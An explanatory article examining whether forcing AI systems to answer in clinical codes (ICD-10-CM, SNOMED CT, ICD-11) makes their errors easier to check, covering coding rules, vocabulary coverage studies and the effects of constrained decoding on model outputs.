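# Do controlled clinical vocabularies make AI outputs more verifiable, or only move the errors?

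## What a clinical code is and what can be checked about it

A clinical code is a short identifier for one clinical concept. For example, N39.0 stands for a urinary tract infection at an unspecified site. Each code comes from a code system, which is a published list of codes with rules for their use. Many writers call this a controlled vocabulary. Hospitals put codes on insurance claims, health agencies use them to count diseases and deaths, and researchers use them to find patients with a given condition. For decades, trained people have chosen the codes by reading the patient's record. Language models can now do this too. Designers of other clinical AI systems often make their models answer in codes, reasoning that software can look up a code but not a sentence.

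How far that theory holds depends on what anyone can check about a code, which varies with the kind of list the code comes from and the steps between the patient's illness and the code.

### Classifications and terminologies

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) began as a list of 179 causes of death that the French physician Jacques Bertillon introduced in 1893 (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005, *Measuring Diagnoses*). Later revisions added codes and were put to new uses. Since October 1983 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has paid hospitals for acute stays by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a payment category that software computes from the codes. The US clinical version, ICD-10-CM, now has more than 70,000 codes.

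ICD-10-CM is a classification, a set of categories designed so that every case of illness fits into one of them. Two federal agencies, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issue the rules for assigning codes. Under their *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), a coder uses an "other specified" code when the record gives a detail for which no code exists, and an "unspecified" code when the record lacks the detail. These codes ensure that every case can be classified. Exclusion notes keep the categories separate. An Excludes1 note, the strict kind, marks two codes that a coder should not report together because the two conditions cannot occur together, such as the congenital and acquired forms of one disease. A patient with several conditions still gets a code for each.

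SNOMED CT, a terminology of about 300,000 codes, was designed to represent what clinicians write, whereas ICD was designed to sort cases for counting. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues, 2018) explains that each concept sits beneath broader concepts in a hierarchy, and that many concepts also have a definition in description logic, a restricted formal language from which software can draw inferences. The definition of myocardial infarction (code 22298006) gives an infarct as the abnormality and heart muscle as its site. From this, software can work out that a myocardial infarction is a disease of the heart, so a search for heart disease will find it.

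A coder may also combine SNOMED CT concepts. For "modest normocytic anaemia", Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues give two codes, one for the anaemia and one for "mild". Because concepts can be combined, a phrase can have more than one plausible encoding. One of their annotators used three codes for a phrase about drug screening of urine, although a single existing concept covered two of the three. Few concepts have a definition in ordinary words, so a person checking a code often has little beyond its name and its logical links. Those links only relate concepts to one another, so they can't be used to check whether a particular patient had a heart attack.

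Clinical AI also uses three narrower systems. LOINC identifies laboratory tests and other clinical measurements. RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, gives drugs standard names and identifiers. The Human Phenotype Ontology lists the abnormalities that occur in human disease, and geneticists use it mainly for rare conditions.

### From disease to payment group

O'Malley and colleagues treat a clinical code as a measurement of the patient's true disease. For a hospital stay, several steps separate the disease from the code.

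The chain starts when a clinician turns a disease into a diagnosis, a word label for what seems to be wrong. The diagnosis can be mistaken because patients leave out symptoms or clinicians fail to ask about them, and for some conditions no test settles the matter. O'Malley and colleagues give the example of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to part of the brain whose symptoms resolve within 24 hours. When they wrote, no blood test or scan could confirm one, and studies they cite found that clinicians agreed on the diagnosis only 57 percent of the time. The kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was just over 0.40.

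The clinician then writes the diagnosis down, and the wording can cause errors of its own. One doctor may call a stroke an "intracerebral hemorrhage" and another may call the same stroke a "cerebrovascular accident". Both are technically correct, but under the ninth revision of ICD the first phrase led to code 431 and the second to code 436. Doctors also leave things out. In a 1985 study of 1,829 Veterans Administration records, which O'Malley and colleagues cite, omissions accounted for over 40 percent of the physicians' errors.

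A coder, who has usually never met the patient, translates the written labels into codes after discharge, though some hospitals have coders begin earlier, when the record is still incomplete. A novice may code renal failure and hypertension separately, while an experienced coder looks for a connection and uses the combination code that covers both. Coders also sometimes list diagnoses in the wrong order. If heart failure caused a patient's respiratory failure, the heart failure should come first as the principal diagnosis, meaning the condition chiefly responsible for the admission, but coders sometimes reverse the two. Some errors are deliberate, because some codes are reimbursed at higher rates than others.

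In the last step, which is purely computational, a program called the grouper assigns the stay to a DRG from the diagnosis and procedure codes and the patient's age, sex and discharge status, according to CMS's *April 2026 Update to the Medicare Severity* (2025). An error at this step nearly always comes from the input. The grouper treats its input as accurate and does not test it, according to CMS's *Update to the Internet Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04 Chapter 3* (2025). In the process that O'Malley and colleagues describe, a physician also attests to the codes, but busy physicians differ greatly in how carefully they do this.

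An AI system can work at any point on the chain, and the resulting code doesn't show where an error entered. A model that codes a finished note does the coder's job, so its codes carry over any errors made earlier. A system that drafts the note from a recorded conversation can introduce an error before any human or AI coder sees the case, and a system that proposes diagnoses from symptoms can do so even earlier.

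### Four checks

Four different tests go by the name of "checking a code", and they differ greatly in cost.

The existence check establishes whether the code is in the release of the code system that applies on the relevant date. Software does this by looking the code up in a table. Medicare's contractors run hospital claims through a program called the Medicare Code Editor. According to CMS, the program selects its version by discharge date and compares every diagnosis and procedure code with a list of valid ones. If a code is not on the list, the contractor returns the claim to the hospital.

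Whether a code is valid depends on the discharge date, because the list changes. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, a notice from an association of clinical documentation specialists, reports 190 new codes, 30 deleted and four revised from October 1, 2026. The deleted code S23.420A, for a first encounter for a sprained sternoclavicular joint, passes for a patient discharged in September 2026 but fails for one discharged in October. Incomplete codes also fail. N39 appears in ICD-10-CM as a category heading, but CMS and NCHS allow only full codes in reporting. The check takes a moment of computing for each code, plus the work of keeping the tables current.

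The rule check establishes whether the code obeys the system's formal rules. Software can also do most of this. The Medicare Code Editor, for example, flags a diagnosis of enlarged prostate in a five-year-old, a 78-year-old giving birth, and a secondary diagnosis that repeats the principal one. CMS calls some of the program's tests "clinical edits", which is misleading to people outside medical billing because the program does not use the medical record. It receives only the codes, the discharge date, and the patient's age, sex and discharge status.

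Some rules still need a person to apply them. ICD-10-CM has an Excludes1 note between F45.8, a code for certain bodily symptoms of psychological origin, and G47.63, sleep-related teeth grinding, because teeth grinding also falls under F45.8 and should not be counted twice. But F45.8 also covers painful menstruation of psychological origin, and a patient could have both that and sleep-related teeth grinding. CMS and NCHS explain that reporting both codes is correct in that case. A coder who cannot tell whether the two conditions are related must ask the clinician.

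For the record check, a trained coder or clinician reads the patient's record and judges whether it supports the code. A second AI model can attempt this, but its judgement then needs checking too. The check takes time because hospital records can be long. Medicare's procedures separate reviews in roughly the same way. The *MCRP Booklet*, a guide to Medicare's claim review programmes, distinguishes "non-complex" review, which needs no clinical review of medical documentation, from "complex" review, which requires licensed professionals to review additional documents.

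The clinical check tests whether the patient had the condition, by accepted clinical criteria. Only a clinician can do this with authority, and it may require test results or an examination that is no longer available. Even then, the answer may be uncertain because diagnosis has no gold standard, as O'Malley and colleagues stress.

Under the official CMS and NCHS rules, coders do not check whether a diagnosis is clinically correct. A statement that the patient has the condition "is sufficient" if it comes from the provider, the physician or other practitioner legally accountable for the diagnosis, whatever criteria the provider used. A coder who follows the rules perfectly will therefore code a disease the patient never had if the provider recorded it. If the record contradicts itself, the coder queries the provider.

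### One note, three codes

In an invented case, a hospital inpatient goes home in November 2026 with a final diagnosis from the physician of "urinary tract infection; sepsis considered and ruled out". Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The patient had burning on urination and a urine test typical of infection, but normal blood pressure and no sign of organ trouble. An AI system might suggest N39.0, A41.9 (sepsis, unspecified organism), or N39.01, which looks like a subdivision of N39.0 but does not exist.

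| Check | N39.0 | A41.9 | N39.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | passes | passes | fails |
| Rule | passes | passes | not reached |
| Record | passes | fails | not reached |
| Clinical | passes | fails | not reached |

The software vendor RapidClaims lists the rules for N39.0 in *N39.0 Urinary tract infection, site not specified*. A coder may not combine N39.0 with certain other codes, including those for a newborn's urinary infection or for an infection of a specified site such as the bladder. The rules also call for a second code to identify the infecting organism. The physician specified neither a site nor an organism, so N39.0 can stand alone.

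A41.9 is wrong here, but it is a real code in the current release and breaks no formal rule. If the system outputs A41.9 followed by N39.0, even the order is correct for a patient admitted with sepsis and a local infection, because CMS and NCHS want the systemic infection coded first. The grouper would accept the pair and compute a payment for sepsis. O'Malley and colleagues use nearly the same substitution as their example of upcoding and put the hospital's gain at over $2,000. Somebody has to read as far as the words "ruled out" to find the error.

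Small changes to the note's wording can change whether a code passes the record check. If the physician had written at discharge that sepsis was "still to be ruled out", A41.9 would have passed, because CMS and NCHS tell hospital coders to treat an uncertain diagnosis at discharge as if it were established. The same words would not justify the code in an outpatient clinic. The inpatient rule has exceptions, including HIV, Zika and COVID-19, for which coders report only confirmed cases. The word "urosepsis" would not have supported any sepsis code until the physician explained what it meant. A model that has learned what sepsis is but not these conventions can accept a code that the record does not support or reject one that it does.

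The record check and the clinical check can also give different results. If the physician had simply written "sepsis" for this patient, A41.9 would have passed the first three checks and failed the clinical check. If the patient had sepsis and the physician wrongly ruled it out, A41.9 would be true of the patient but fail the record check.

### Verifiable errors and moved errors

Free text can also be checked. If the system had written "urinary tract infection without sepsis", a coder could compare that with the record, and a clinician could compare it with the patient. A code certainly adds the existence check and the rule check, which are the easiest to do. It may also make the record check quicker, since the reviewer has a definite claim to judge and published rules to judge it by. But a code also loses information, since N39.0 alone doesn't show that anyone considered sepsis.

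Coded output is more verifiable than free text if the same checking effort finds more of the errors that matter. Coding has only moved the errors if they remain, but in places the easiest checks don't cover.

Which errors matter depends on how the codes are used. O'Malley and colleagues point out that a study of deaths among people hospitalised for influenza may need a different level of accuracy from a system that pays for expensive surgery. Omissions are errors too, and they are easy to forget because each of the four checks starts from a code the system proposed. If the patient with the urinary infection also had diabetes and the system returned only N39.0, that code would still pass every check. Only a reader who searched the whole record for uncoded conditions would notice the omission.

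Suppose a model assigns 1,000 codes and gets 100 wrong, of which 60 are invented and 40 are valid codes that do not describe the patient. Checking whether each code exists in the vocabulary finds the 60 invented ones with almost no effort. A reviewer who then checks 50 of the remaining 940 codes at random against the patient records can expect to find about two more errors, for a total of about 62 of the 100.

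Now the designer blocks the model from producing any code that is not on the list. In the best case, the model gives the right code in all 60 places where it used to invent one, leaving 40 errors. The output is more accurate, but the same review of 50 codes will find only about two of those errors. In the worst case, the model gives a wrong but valid code in all 60 places. There are still 100 errors, the existence check finds none of them, and the reviewer can expect to find five. Every code passes the existence check in both cases, so the designer cannot tell from the 100 percent pass rate which one has happened.

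## Choosing a code system and a level of detail

Designers must choose which list of codes the model will use before they can block invalid codes, and that choice limits which errors anyone can find later. If the list has only one code for pneumonia, a model that mistakes viral pneumonia for bacterial pneumonia outputs the same code as a model that gets it right, so checking the code won't reveal the mistake.

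### What a code leaves out

Coding often drops a doctor's uncertainty about a diagnosis. US hospital coders report uncertain diagnoses as if they were established, including the sepsis "still to be ruled out" in the invented case. CMS and NCHS base this rule on the care the patient received, because the tests and first treatments for a suspected condition resemble those for a confirmed one. *Coding rules for uncertain and "ruled out" diagnoses in ICD-10 and ICD-11* (Atolagbe, Romano and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rule also lets the hospital be paid as if the diagnosis were certain. Outpatient coders instead report what is certain at that visit, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result. Both rules remain in the guidelines that took effect on October 1, 2026.

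Atolagbe and colleagues compared several countries' coding rules. Under those rules, the code for a patient with chest pain and a final diagnosis of "probable myocardial infarction" depends on the country where the coder works.

| Setting | What the coder reports |
|---|---|
| US, inpatient | Myocardial infarction |
| US, outpatient | Chest pain |
| Canada | Myocardial infarction, with the prefix Q for doubt |
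| Australia | Myocardial infarction |
| UK | Myocardial infarction, if the consultant cannot be reached |
| South Africa | Chest pain |

In the UK, writing "likely" instead of "probable" would lead the coder to report the chest pain. In Australia, listing a second suspected disease would have the same effect.

Suppose an AI system reads "possible myocardial infarction" in a US inpatient record and wrongly takes it as definite. It produces the same code as a careful human coder, so a reviewer cannot detect the misreading from the code. In Canada, where a Q marks an uncertain diagnosis, the missing Q would reveal the error. Designers can get the same benefit by adding a field for certainty. *Coding undiagnosed rare disease patients in health information systems*, which sets out the advice of a European project, recommends recording whether a rare disease is suspected, confirmed or undetermined.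 ICD-11, the newest international revision, lets coders add codes for "provisional diagnosis" and "differential diagnosis" to a disease code, but Atolagbe and colleagues note that the World Health Organization's guide defines neither term.

Other US rules also have coders record uncertain diagnoses as confirmed. If a hospital doctor writes "either/or" between two diagnoses, CMS and NCHS tell the coder to report both as confirmed, so a patient with one disease can appear to have two. Coders also treat a "borderline" diagnosis as confirmed unless the classification has a separate entry for the borderline condition, as it does for borderline diabetes.

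Codes mostly fail to record that a diagnosis was ruled out. The international version of ICD-10 has a code, Z03.4, for a suspected heart attack that doctors investigated and ruled out. The US version omits it, along with many similar codes. As a result, a missing sepsis code looks the same whether the physician ruled out sepsis or the system overlooked it.

Coded data show severity only if the code system has a way to express it. An acute exacerbation of chronic leukaemia, for example, gets the ICD-10-CM code for chronic leukaemia. US hospitals record timing separately, with a flag that shows whether each condition was present on admission. But each code gets only one flag, even when it covers more than one condition. If a patient arrives with a stomach ulcer that starts bleeding on the ward, the coder marks the combined code for ulcer and bleeding as not present on admission, so the ulcer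 also appears to have begun in hospital.

Codes carry little of the clinician's reasoning, and sometimes they imply reasoning the clinician never wrote down. Where the ICD-10-CM index links two conditions by the word "with", CMS and NCHS tell coders to presume that one caused the other unless the record clearly states otherwise or another rule requires a documented link. Coders therefore assign a code for diabetic kidney disease when a record lists type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease separately. A reviewer who checks the record for the clinician's statement of that link may not find one, even though the code is correct.

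Coding can also easily lose the purpose of an action. A nurse may measure blood pressure at the start of treatment to help with diagnosis and again later to check for a drug's side effects. As Ingvar, Blom and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Annotation of Health Care Pathways*, the procedure is the same both times, so a code for the procedure alone doesn't show why it was done.

Schuler, Sedlmayr and Henke (2026), in *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making*, looked for SNOMED CT concepts for 189 factors that influence doctors' decisions, from patients' preferences to the doctor's own workload. They found a concept for 81.5 percent of the factors, but one with the same meaning for only 57 percent. Coverage was worst for institutional factors, where half of the 14 had no match. Even a perfect match would record only that a factor was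 present, such as a heavy workload, and not that it led a doctor to postpone a test.

### How much of a record a system can express

Researchers test a code system's coverage by looking for codes that match phrases from real records. Berger, Rustemeier and colleagues (2021) did this for a German registry in *How to design a registry for undiagnosed patients*. They searched three systems for 80 symptoms, findings and diagnoses from ten patient files. SNOMED CT had an exact match for 98 percent, the Human Phenotype Ontology for 73 percent and LOINC for 31 percent.

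The inexact matches show how a vocabulary can create errors. For Raynaud's phenomenon, in which fingers or toes turn white or blue in the cold, SNOMED CT had an exact code. The Human Phenotype Ontology had only broader ones, such as "cyanosis". The nearest LOINC code was for the form caused by vibrating tools such as pneumatic hammers. A model that had to answer in LOINC could record the patient as having an occupational disease by choosing the closest valid code. LOINC did badly largely because it was built to name tests. For example, it has a code for measuring sodium but none for low sodium as a finding.

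One researcher extracted the terms, translated them into English and judged the matches, so the exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable, but the gap between SNOMED CT and LOINC is too large to result from this. Berger and colleagues still preferred the Human Phenotype Ontology for their registry because it is free and rare disease specialists already use it widely.

In a larger study, *Coding of procedures documented by general practitioners in Swedish primary care*, Vikström, Hägglund and colleagues (2012) compared SNOMED CT with KVÅ, a much coarser Swedish national classification with 9,329 categories. They found 417 procedures in 200 record entries and coded them in both systems. KVÅ had no code for 22.8 percent of the procedures, and SNOMED CT had none for 4.3 percent. The difference in precision was greater. In SNOMED CT, 206 codings matched the text completely, compared with only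 10 in KVÅ.

The largest group of procedures that KVÅ could not express was advice to get in touch again if necessary, such as "Returns if she does not improve". A system limited to KVÅ would drop this advice from every record, and a reviewer who checked only the codes would not notice. KVÅ also had only one code, "Referral NOS" (not otherwise specified), for all 55 referrals that the researchers coded with it, while SNOMED CT let them distinguish 19 kinds of recipient. If a model misread a referral to a surgeon as a referral to radiology, its KVÅ code would still be correct.

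High coverage can make codes harder to search later. Delvaux, Vaes and colleagues (2020), in *Coding Systems for Clinical Decision Support*, studied software that reminds clinicians of guideline recommendations. The software needs a list of every code that could indicate a condition, and it will miss patients whose code is not on the list. They built lists for ten diagnoses from three recommendations on preventive care. They could express nine of the ten in SNOMED CT, eight in ICD-10 and two in ICPC-2, a coarser classification for primary care. But the SNOMED CT lists had a median of 11 codes and as many as 219, while the ICD-10 lists had a median of one and at most three.

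The difference largely disappeared if the software could follow SNOMED CT's hierarchy, because one instruction could then include all the narrower concepts. A designer who chooses SNOMED CT therefore needs software that can use the hierarchy. ICD-10 lists can also grow long. In a working system with 790 diagnosis concepts, the longest list had 53 codes.

### Codes for whatever is left over

ICD-10-CM has "other specified" codes, also called "not elsewhere classified" (NEC), for details in the record that have no code of their own. It also has "unspecified" codes, called "not otherwise specified" (NOS), for details missing from the record. Some categories have no "unspecified" code, and the "other specified" code may serve for both. In those categories, a reader of the data can't tell whether the detail had no code or was missing from the record.

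In *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998), the informatics researcher James Cimino advised against "not elsewhere classified" (NEC) codes. An NEC code can be defined only by exclusion, so its meaning changes whenever someone adds a related code. To check an NEC code, a reviewer has to know which other codes were available when it was assigned. Cimino did not object to "not otherwise specified" (NOS) codes, which only show that nobody added a modifier.

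Unspecified codes cause a different difficulty because they are nearly always true. "Pneumonia, unspecified organism" describes any patient with pneumonia. But if the record names the organism, the code is too vague, because CMS and NCHS require the most specific code that the record supports. A reviewer must therefore check whether the record supports the code and whether it supports a more specific one. That takes more reading, and a model can score well on a careless check by using vague codes.

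Banning unspecified codes would be a mistake, because CMS and NCHS describe them as sometimes necessary and consider it inappropriate to choose a specific code that the record does not support. A model that never uses them probably produces some codes that are more specific than the record supports.

### Combining codes

Post-coordination means combining codes to express one meaning. SNOMED CT allows this, and ICD-11 has introduced it to the ICD family. Mabon, Steinum and Chute (2022), in *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11*, explain that coders link two or more codes into a cluster and report the cluster as a unit. The cluster for cancer of the left breast is 2C6Z&XK8G, where XK8G specifies the left side.

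Clusters of codes can restore some of what single codes leave out, including severity and doubt, but they are harder to check. Each part may be valid even when the whole makes no sense, as in Cimino's example of a "compound greenstick fracture of the stapes", an implausible injury to a tiny bone in the middle ear. Software that only checks whether each part exists would accept it, so it also needs rules about which parts belong together. The 2026 review *ICD-11 and diabetes* describes a cancer registry study that found no such safeguard against invalid combinations of a tumour's stage, grade and cell type.

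Coders also leave out parts of a code cluster. In Chile's 2025 pilot of ICD-11, which the review also describes, reviewers found 33 errors in the main diagnoses of 457 hospital discharges. Missing post-coordination accounted for 97 percent of them. An incomplete cluster is usually a valid code for something more general, so a lookup won't reveal the omission. Some patients in a Chinese pilot needed up to eight codes, any of which a coder or a model could omit.

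A new release can also add another way to express the same meaning. In Cimino's example, a user records pneumonia with the modifier "left lower lobe", and a later release adds a single concept for left lower lobe pneumonia. A program that compares codes character by character would count the two entries as a disagreement. Software can recognise them as equivalent only if the vocabulary defines the new concept in terms of the old ones. One remedy is to offer users ready-made clusters of codes, as the World Health Organization's coding tool does for left breast cancer. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision*, a report on China's national pilot, says this greatly reduces the work of choosing the parts.

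### Cimino's requirements and the four checks

Cimino drew his list of twelve requirements from a decade of research on vocabularies that many different programs could share. Checking was therefore not his main concern, but several of the requirements help with it.

| Requirement | Meaning | Use in checking |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Enough terms, and a method for adding more | A correct code is available |
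| Concept orientation | One meaning per term, one term per meaning | The reviewer knows what the code claims |
| Concept permanence | A concept's meaning never changes | Old codes remain interpretable |
| Nonsemantic identifiers | The identifier itself carries no meaning | Little direct use |
| Polyhierarchy | A concept can have several parents | Software can find related codes |
| Formal definitions | Software can process the links that define a concept | Rule checks, and detecting equivalent codes |
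| No NEC codes | No concept defined by exclusion | The reviewer need not know the rest of the list |
| Multiple granularities | Both broad and narrow concepts | The code can match the detail in the record |
| Multiple consistent views | Users can merge or hide levels | Evaluators can score at several levels |
| Context | Information about how a concept is used | Doubt and negation can stay visible |
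| Graceful evolution | Documented reasons for every change | Existence checks on older data |
| Recognised redundancy | Software detects two codings of one meaning | Fewer false disagreements |

Concept orientation, multiple granularities and context matter most for the record check. "MI" could mean myocardial infarction or mitral insufficiency, and a reviewer can't compare it with the record until they know which one is meant. Even then, the reviewer needs the context, because the record might mention myocardial infarction as a current illness, a past one, a relative's illness or something the doctor ruled out.

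None of the twelve helps much with the clinical check, because formal definitions only link concepts to one another. Ingvar and colleagues add that SNOMED CT has no explicit diagnostic criteria, so two hospitals can use the same code for different clinical situations.

The requirements can also make simple checks harder. ICD-10 codes show their place in the hierarchy, contrary to Cimino's advice, and Delvaux and colleagues note that this is convenient. A search for everything beginning with K29 finds all ten subcategories of gastritis and duodenitis. SNOMED CT identifiers have no such pattern, which makes the hierarchy easier to reorganise but means simpler software can't find related codes this way.

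ICD-10-CM also falls short of the list's requirement on "not elsewhere classified" (NEC) codes. ICD-11 comes closer to the list in some respects, with permanent identifiers and short written definitions, according to *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*. SNOMED International, which publishes SNOMED CT, uses the list as a standard for its own work. Its training page *Medical Vocabularies* explains how SNOMED CT meets the requirements.

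### Detail against agreement

Coarse codes are easier to get right but convey less. Until October 2026, ICD-10-CM had a single code for all adults with a body mass index of 19.9 or less. It now has separate codes for 18.4 or less and for 18.5 to 19.9, according to Norwood's *New 2027 ICD-10 codes are out (effective Oct. 1)*. The usual threshold for underweight is 18.5, so the old code covered both underweight patients and patients of normal weight. If a model recorded an index of 19.5 for a patient whose index was 17, it would have produced the correct code under the old list but a wrong one under the new list.

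Detailed codes make such errors visible, but they also give coders more chances to choose differently. Ingvar and colleagues counted about 200 SNOMED CT concepts for blood pressure and 2,539 terms related to diabetes, and they consider this much choice error-prone in everyday work. Two specialists working independently chose the same SNOMED CT concept for only 69 percent of Schuler and colleagues' 189 factors.

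The definition of a match can change a result as much as the coders do. *Field testing a new ICD coding system* compared codes for 2,018 main conditions in ICD-11 and in Canada's version of ICD-10. The codes matched completely for 69.5 percent of the conditions. Counting partial matches raised the figure to 86.3 percent, but these included a stone in the ureter paired with a stone in the kidney. Whether those two diagnoses count as the same answer depends on what the data are for.

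Merging codes can never lower the share of answers that match, because two identical codes stay identical after merging. It can raise that share a great deal even if the model has not improved. Suppose a model codes 100 invented records of patients with type 2 diabetes, 40 with no complications, 30 with diabetic kidney disease and 30 with diabetic nerve damage.

| Correct code | Records | Correct | Wrong, but still type 2 | Coded as type 1 |
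|---|---|---|---|---|
| E11.9, no complications | 40 | 34 | 4 | 2 |
| E11.22, kidney disease | 30 | 18 | 11 | 1 |
| E11.40, nerve damage | 30 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 25 | 5 |

Suppose the model codes 70 of 100 patients correctly. If the evaluator merges the three correct codes into "type 2 diabetes", accuracy rises to 95 percent, although the model's answers are the same. Suppose also that in 18 of the 25 errors no longer counted, the model had coded patients with kidney disease or nerve damage as having no complications. Those 18 errors matter most to a clinic that uses the codes to arrange kidney tests or foot examinations.

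The model's higher score, 95 percent on the merged code, is also less impressive than it looks. A program that gave every patient the code for uncomplicated type 2 diabetes, without reading anything, would score 100 percent on that measure. The same program would score 40 percent on the detailed codes, where the model scores 70 percent.

The right level of detail depends on the use. *ICD-11 extension codes support detailed clinical abstraction and comprehensive classification* points out that cancer registries need more detail about tissue than hospital payment systems do. When one set of codes must serve several uses, it is safer to have the model give the most specific code that the record supports and let each user merge codes afterwards. A user can turn E11.22 into "type 2 diabetes", but recovering the kidney disease from the merged code requires going back to the record.

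## Restricting a model's output to valid codes

Designers can stop a model from giving any answer that is not on a chosen list of codes. In the earlier example of 1,000 codes, blocking the 60 invented ones left between 40 and 100 errors, depending on what the model gave instead. Experiments published in 2026 found cases close to both extremes. They also found that restricting the output can remove warning signs that a reviewer could have used.

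### Four methods

In the simplest method, the model writes a code as ordinary text and software looks it up in the current release of the vocabulary. If the code is missing, the software prompts the model to try again, up to a set number of times. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes an ICD-10 coding system with this kind of lookup and proves that no non-existent code can get through, because the software rejects everything outside the codebook. The proof does not cover real codes for conditions the patient does not have.

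A lookup leaves a log of failed attempts, and a code that took three tries may need closer review. Instead of retrying, some systems replace an invalid code with the valid code closest in spelling. That would sensibly change the invented N39.01 to N39.0. But SNOMED CT identifiers carry no meaning, so the closest match may belong to an unrelated concept.

With retrieval, software finds a few candidate codes and the model picks one. *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* describes a system that does this for diagnoses, drugs and operations. The system turns every code's description and the phrase from the record into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the ten codes closest to the phrase and has a language model choose among them. If even the closest code is not very similar,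 the system keeps the code that the model first generated without retrieval, so invented codes can still get through.

A classifier scores each code on a fixed list and outputs the highest-scoring ones, so it cannot invent a code. However, it can only be as current as its list, and it may do badly on codes that were rare or absent in its training records. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial Amazon system that selects only existing SNOMED CT codes. The system invented none, but about 3.5 percent of the distinct codes it gave were retired.

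A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text often a few characters long. At each step, it gives every possible token a probability, and constrained decoding blocks the tokens that cannot lead to a permitted code.

To find those tokens, software arranges the codes in a tree, called a trie, where codes with the same beginning share a branch. Suppose the list contains only A41.9, N39.0, N39.3 and N39.41. The model can start with A or N. After "N39." it can continue with 0, 3 or 4. If it chooses 0, the code is complete and the model has to stop, so it can never write N39.01. If it chooses 4, it must continue with 1. As *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains, software sets the logarithm of each blocked token's probability to minus infinity, which makes the probability zero.

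Real tokens complicate this because one token can cover several characters and so cross several branches at once. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, solve this by working out in advance which tokens fit at each point in the tree. Their software prepares a list of 100,000 entries in less than a tenth of a second. Among commercial services when they wrote, OpenAI allowed only 1,000 values and Google's Gemini failed at about 120. The 2026 edition of ICD-10-CM has 74,719 codes, so a designer who relies on such a service may first have to narrow the list by retrieval.

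Xu and Bouyarmane also tried the full ICD-10-CM list. When the tree restricted its output, the model always gave a valid code but never the correct one. Accuracy was also zero when the model wrote freely and software matched its answer to the most similar code. They attribute this to the model's limited ability to choose among so many codes, which no decoding method can fix.

### What happens to the blocked probability

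After blocking some tokens, the software has to rescale the probabilities of the others so that they add up to one. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, set out the arithmetic. Let p(t) be the probability that the model gives to token t, and let A be the set of tokens allowed at this step. Then:

α = the sum of p(t) over every token t in A

q(t) = p(t) / α if t is in A, and q(t) = 0 if it is not

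The model then chooses its next token using q instead of p. Reddy and colleagues call α the feasible mass, and 1 − α is the total probability p gave to the tokens the software blocked. They measure the distortion at each step as log(1/α), which is zero when nothing is blocked and grows without limit as α approaches zero.

In an invented example, a discharge note mentions an antibiotic commonly used for bladder infections, but the diagnosis line is blank. A human coder would ask the physician. For simplicity, each possible answer is a single token.

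| Answer | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| "The note gives no diagnosis" | 0.90 | 0 |
| N39.0, urinary tract infection | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| N30.90, bladder inflammation | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| All other codes | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Here α is 0.10, so rescaling multiplies every code's probability by ten. The system outputs N39.0 with an apparent confidence of 80 percent, although the model had put 90 percent of its probability on a warning that the diagnosis was missing.

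Suppose a second note clearly documents a urinary tract infection. The model gives N39.0 a probability of 0.784, other codes 0.196 and the warning 0.02. After blocking, N39.0 again has a probability of 0.80. Both patients get the same code with the same confidence, and the code passes the existence check and the rule check each time. Unless the system has saved α, a reviewer has to open the first patient's record to find that it contains no diagnosis.

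### Token by token or code by code

A code usually takes several tokens, and blocking them one at a time can change which code wins. The alternative is to calculate the model's probability for each complete code and divide all of them by the same total, which keeps the valid codes in the model's original order. Under token-by-token blocking, Reddy and colleagues show, each code has its own divisor:

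new probability of a code = original probability of the code / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

Here α₁ to αₙ are the feasible masses at each step toward that code. A code therefore gains more if the model put most of its probability on invalid continuations at those steps.

For example, suppose the permitted list contains only A41.9 (sepsis) and N39.0 (urinary tract infection). The model first gives A41 a probability of 0.6 and N39 0.4. After A41, it gives the valid ending ".9" a probability of only 0.1 and spreads the other 0.9 over endings that do not exist. After N39, it gives the valid ending ".0" a probability of 0.9.

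| Code | Model's original probability | Rescaled over whole codes | Blocked token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A41.9 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| N39.0 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The model originally gave the urinary infection six times the probability of sepsis, but token-by-token blocking makes sepsis the more likely output. At the first step, both A41 and N39 are allowed, and A41 is more probable. The invalid endings are blocked only at the second step, when the decoder can no longer go back to N39 and has to write ".9", however improbable that was.

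Designers can avoid this by scoring complete codes. That is practical for ten retrieved candidates but expensive for the whole of ICD-10-CM.

### How often models invent codes

Published error rates differ greatly, partly because some studies test whether a model can recall codes from memory and others let it look them up. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) tested recall in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*. They gave four models the official descriptions of more than 27,000 codes from a year of care at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and asked for the codes. Fox, in *LLMs are not ready to automate clinical coding, says Mount Sinai study*, reports that GPT-4 did best but gave the exact code for only 33.9 percent of the ICD-10-CM descriptions and 45.9 percent of those from the older ICD-9-CM. Some of the errors were real codes for the wrong condition, so these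 figures don't measure how often the models invented codes.

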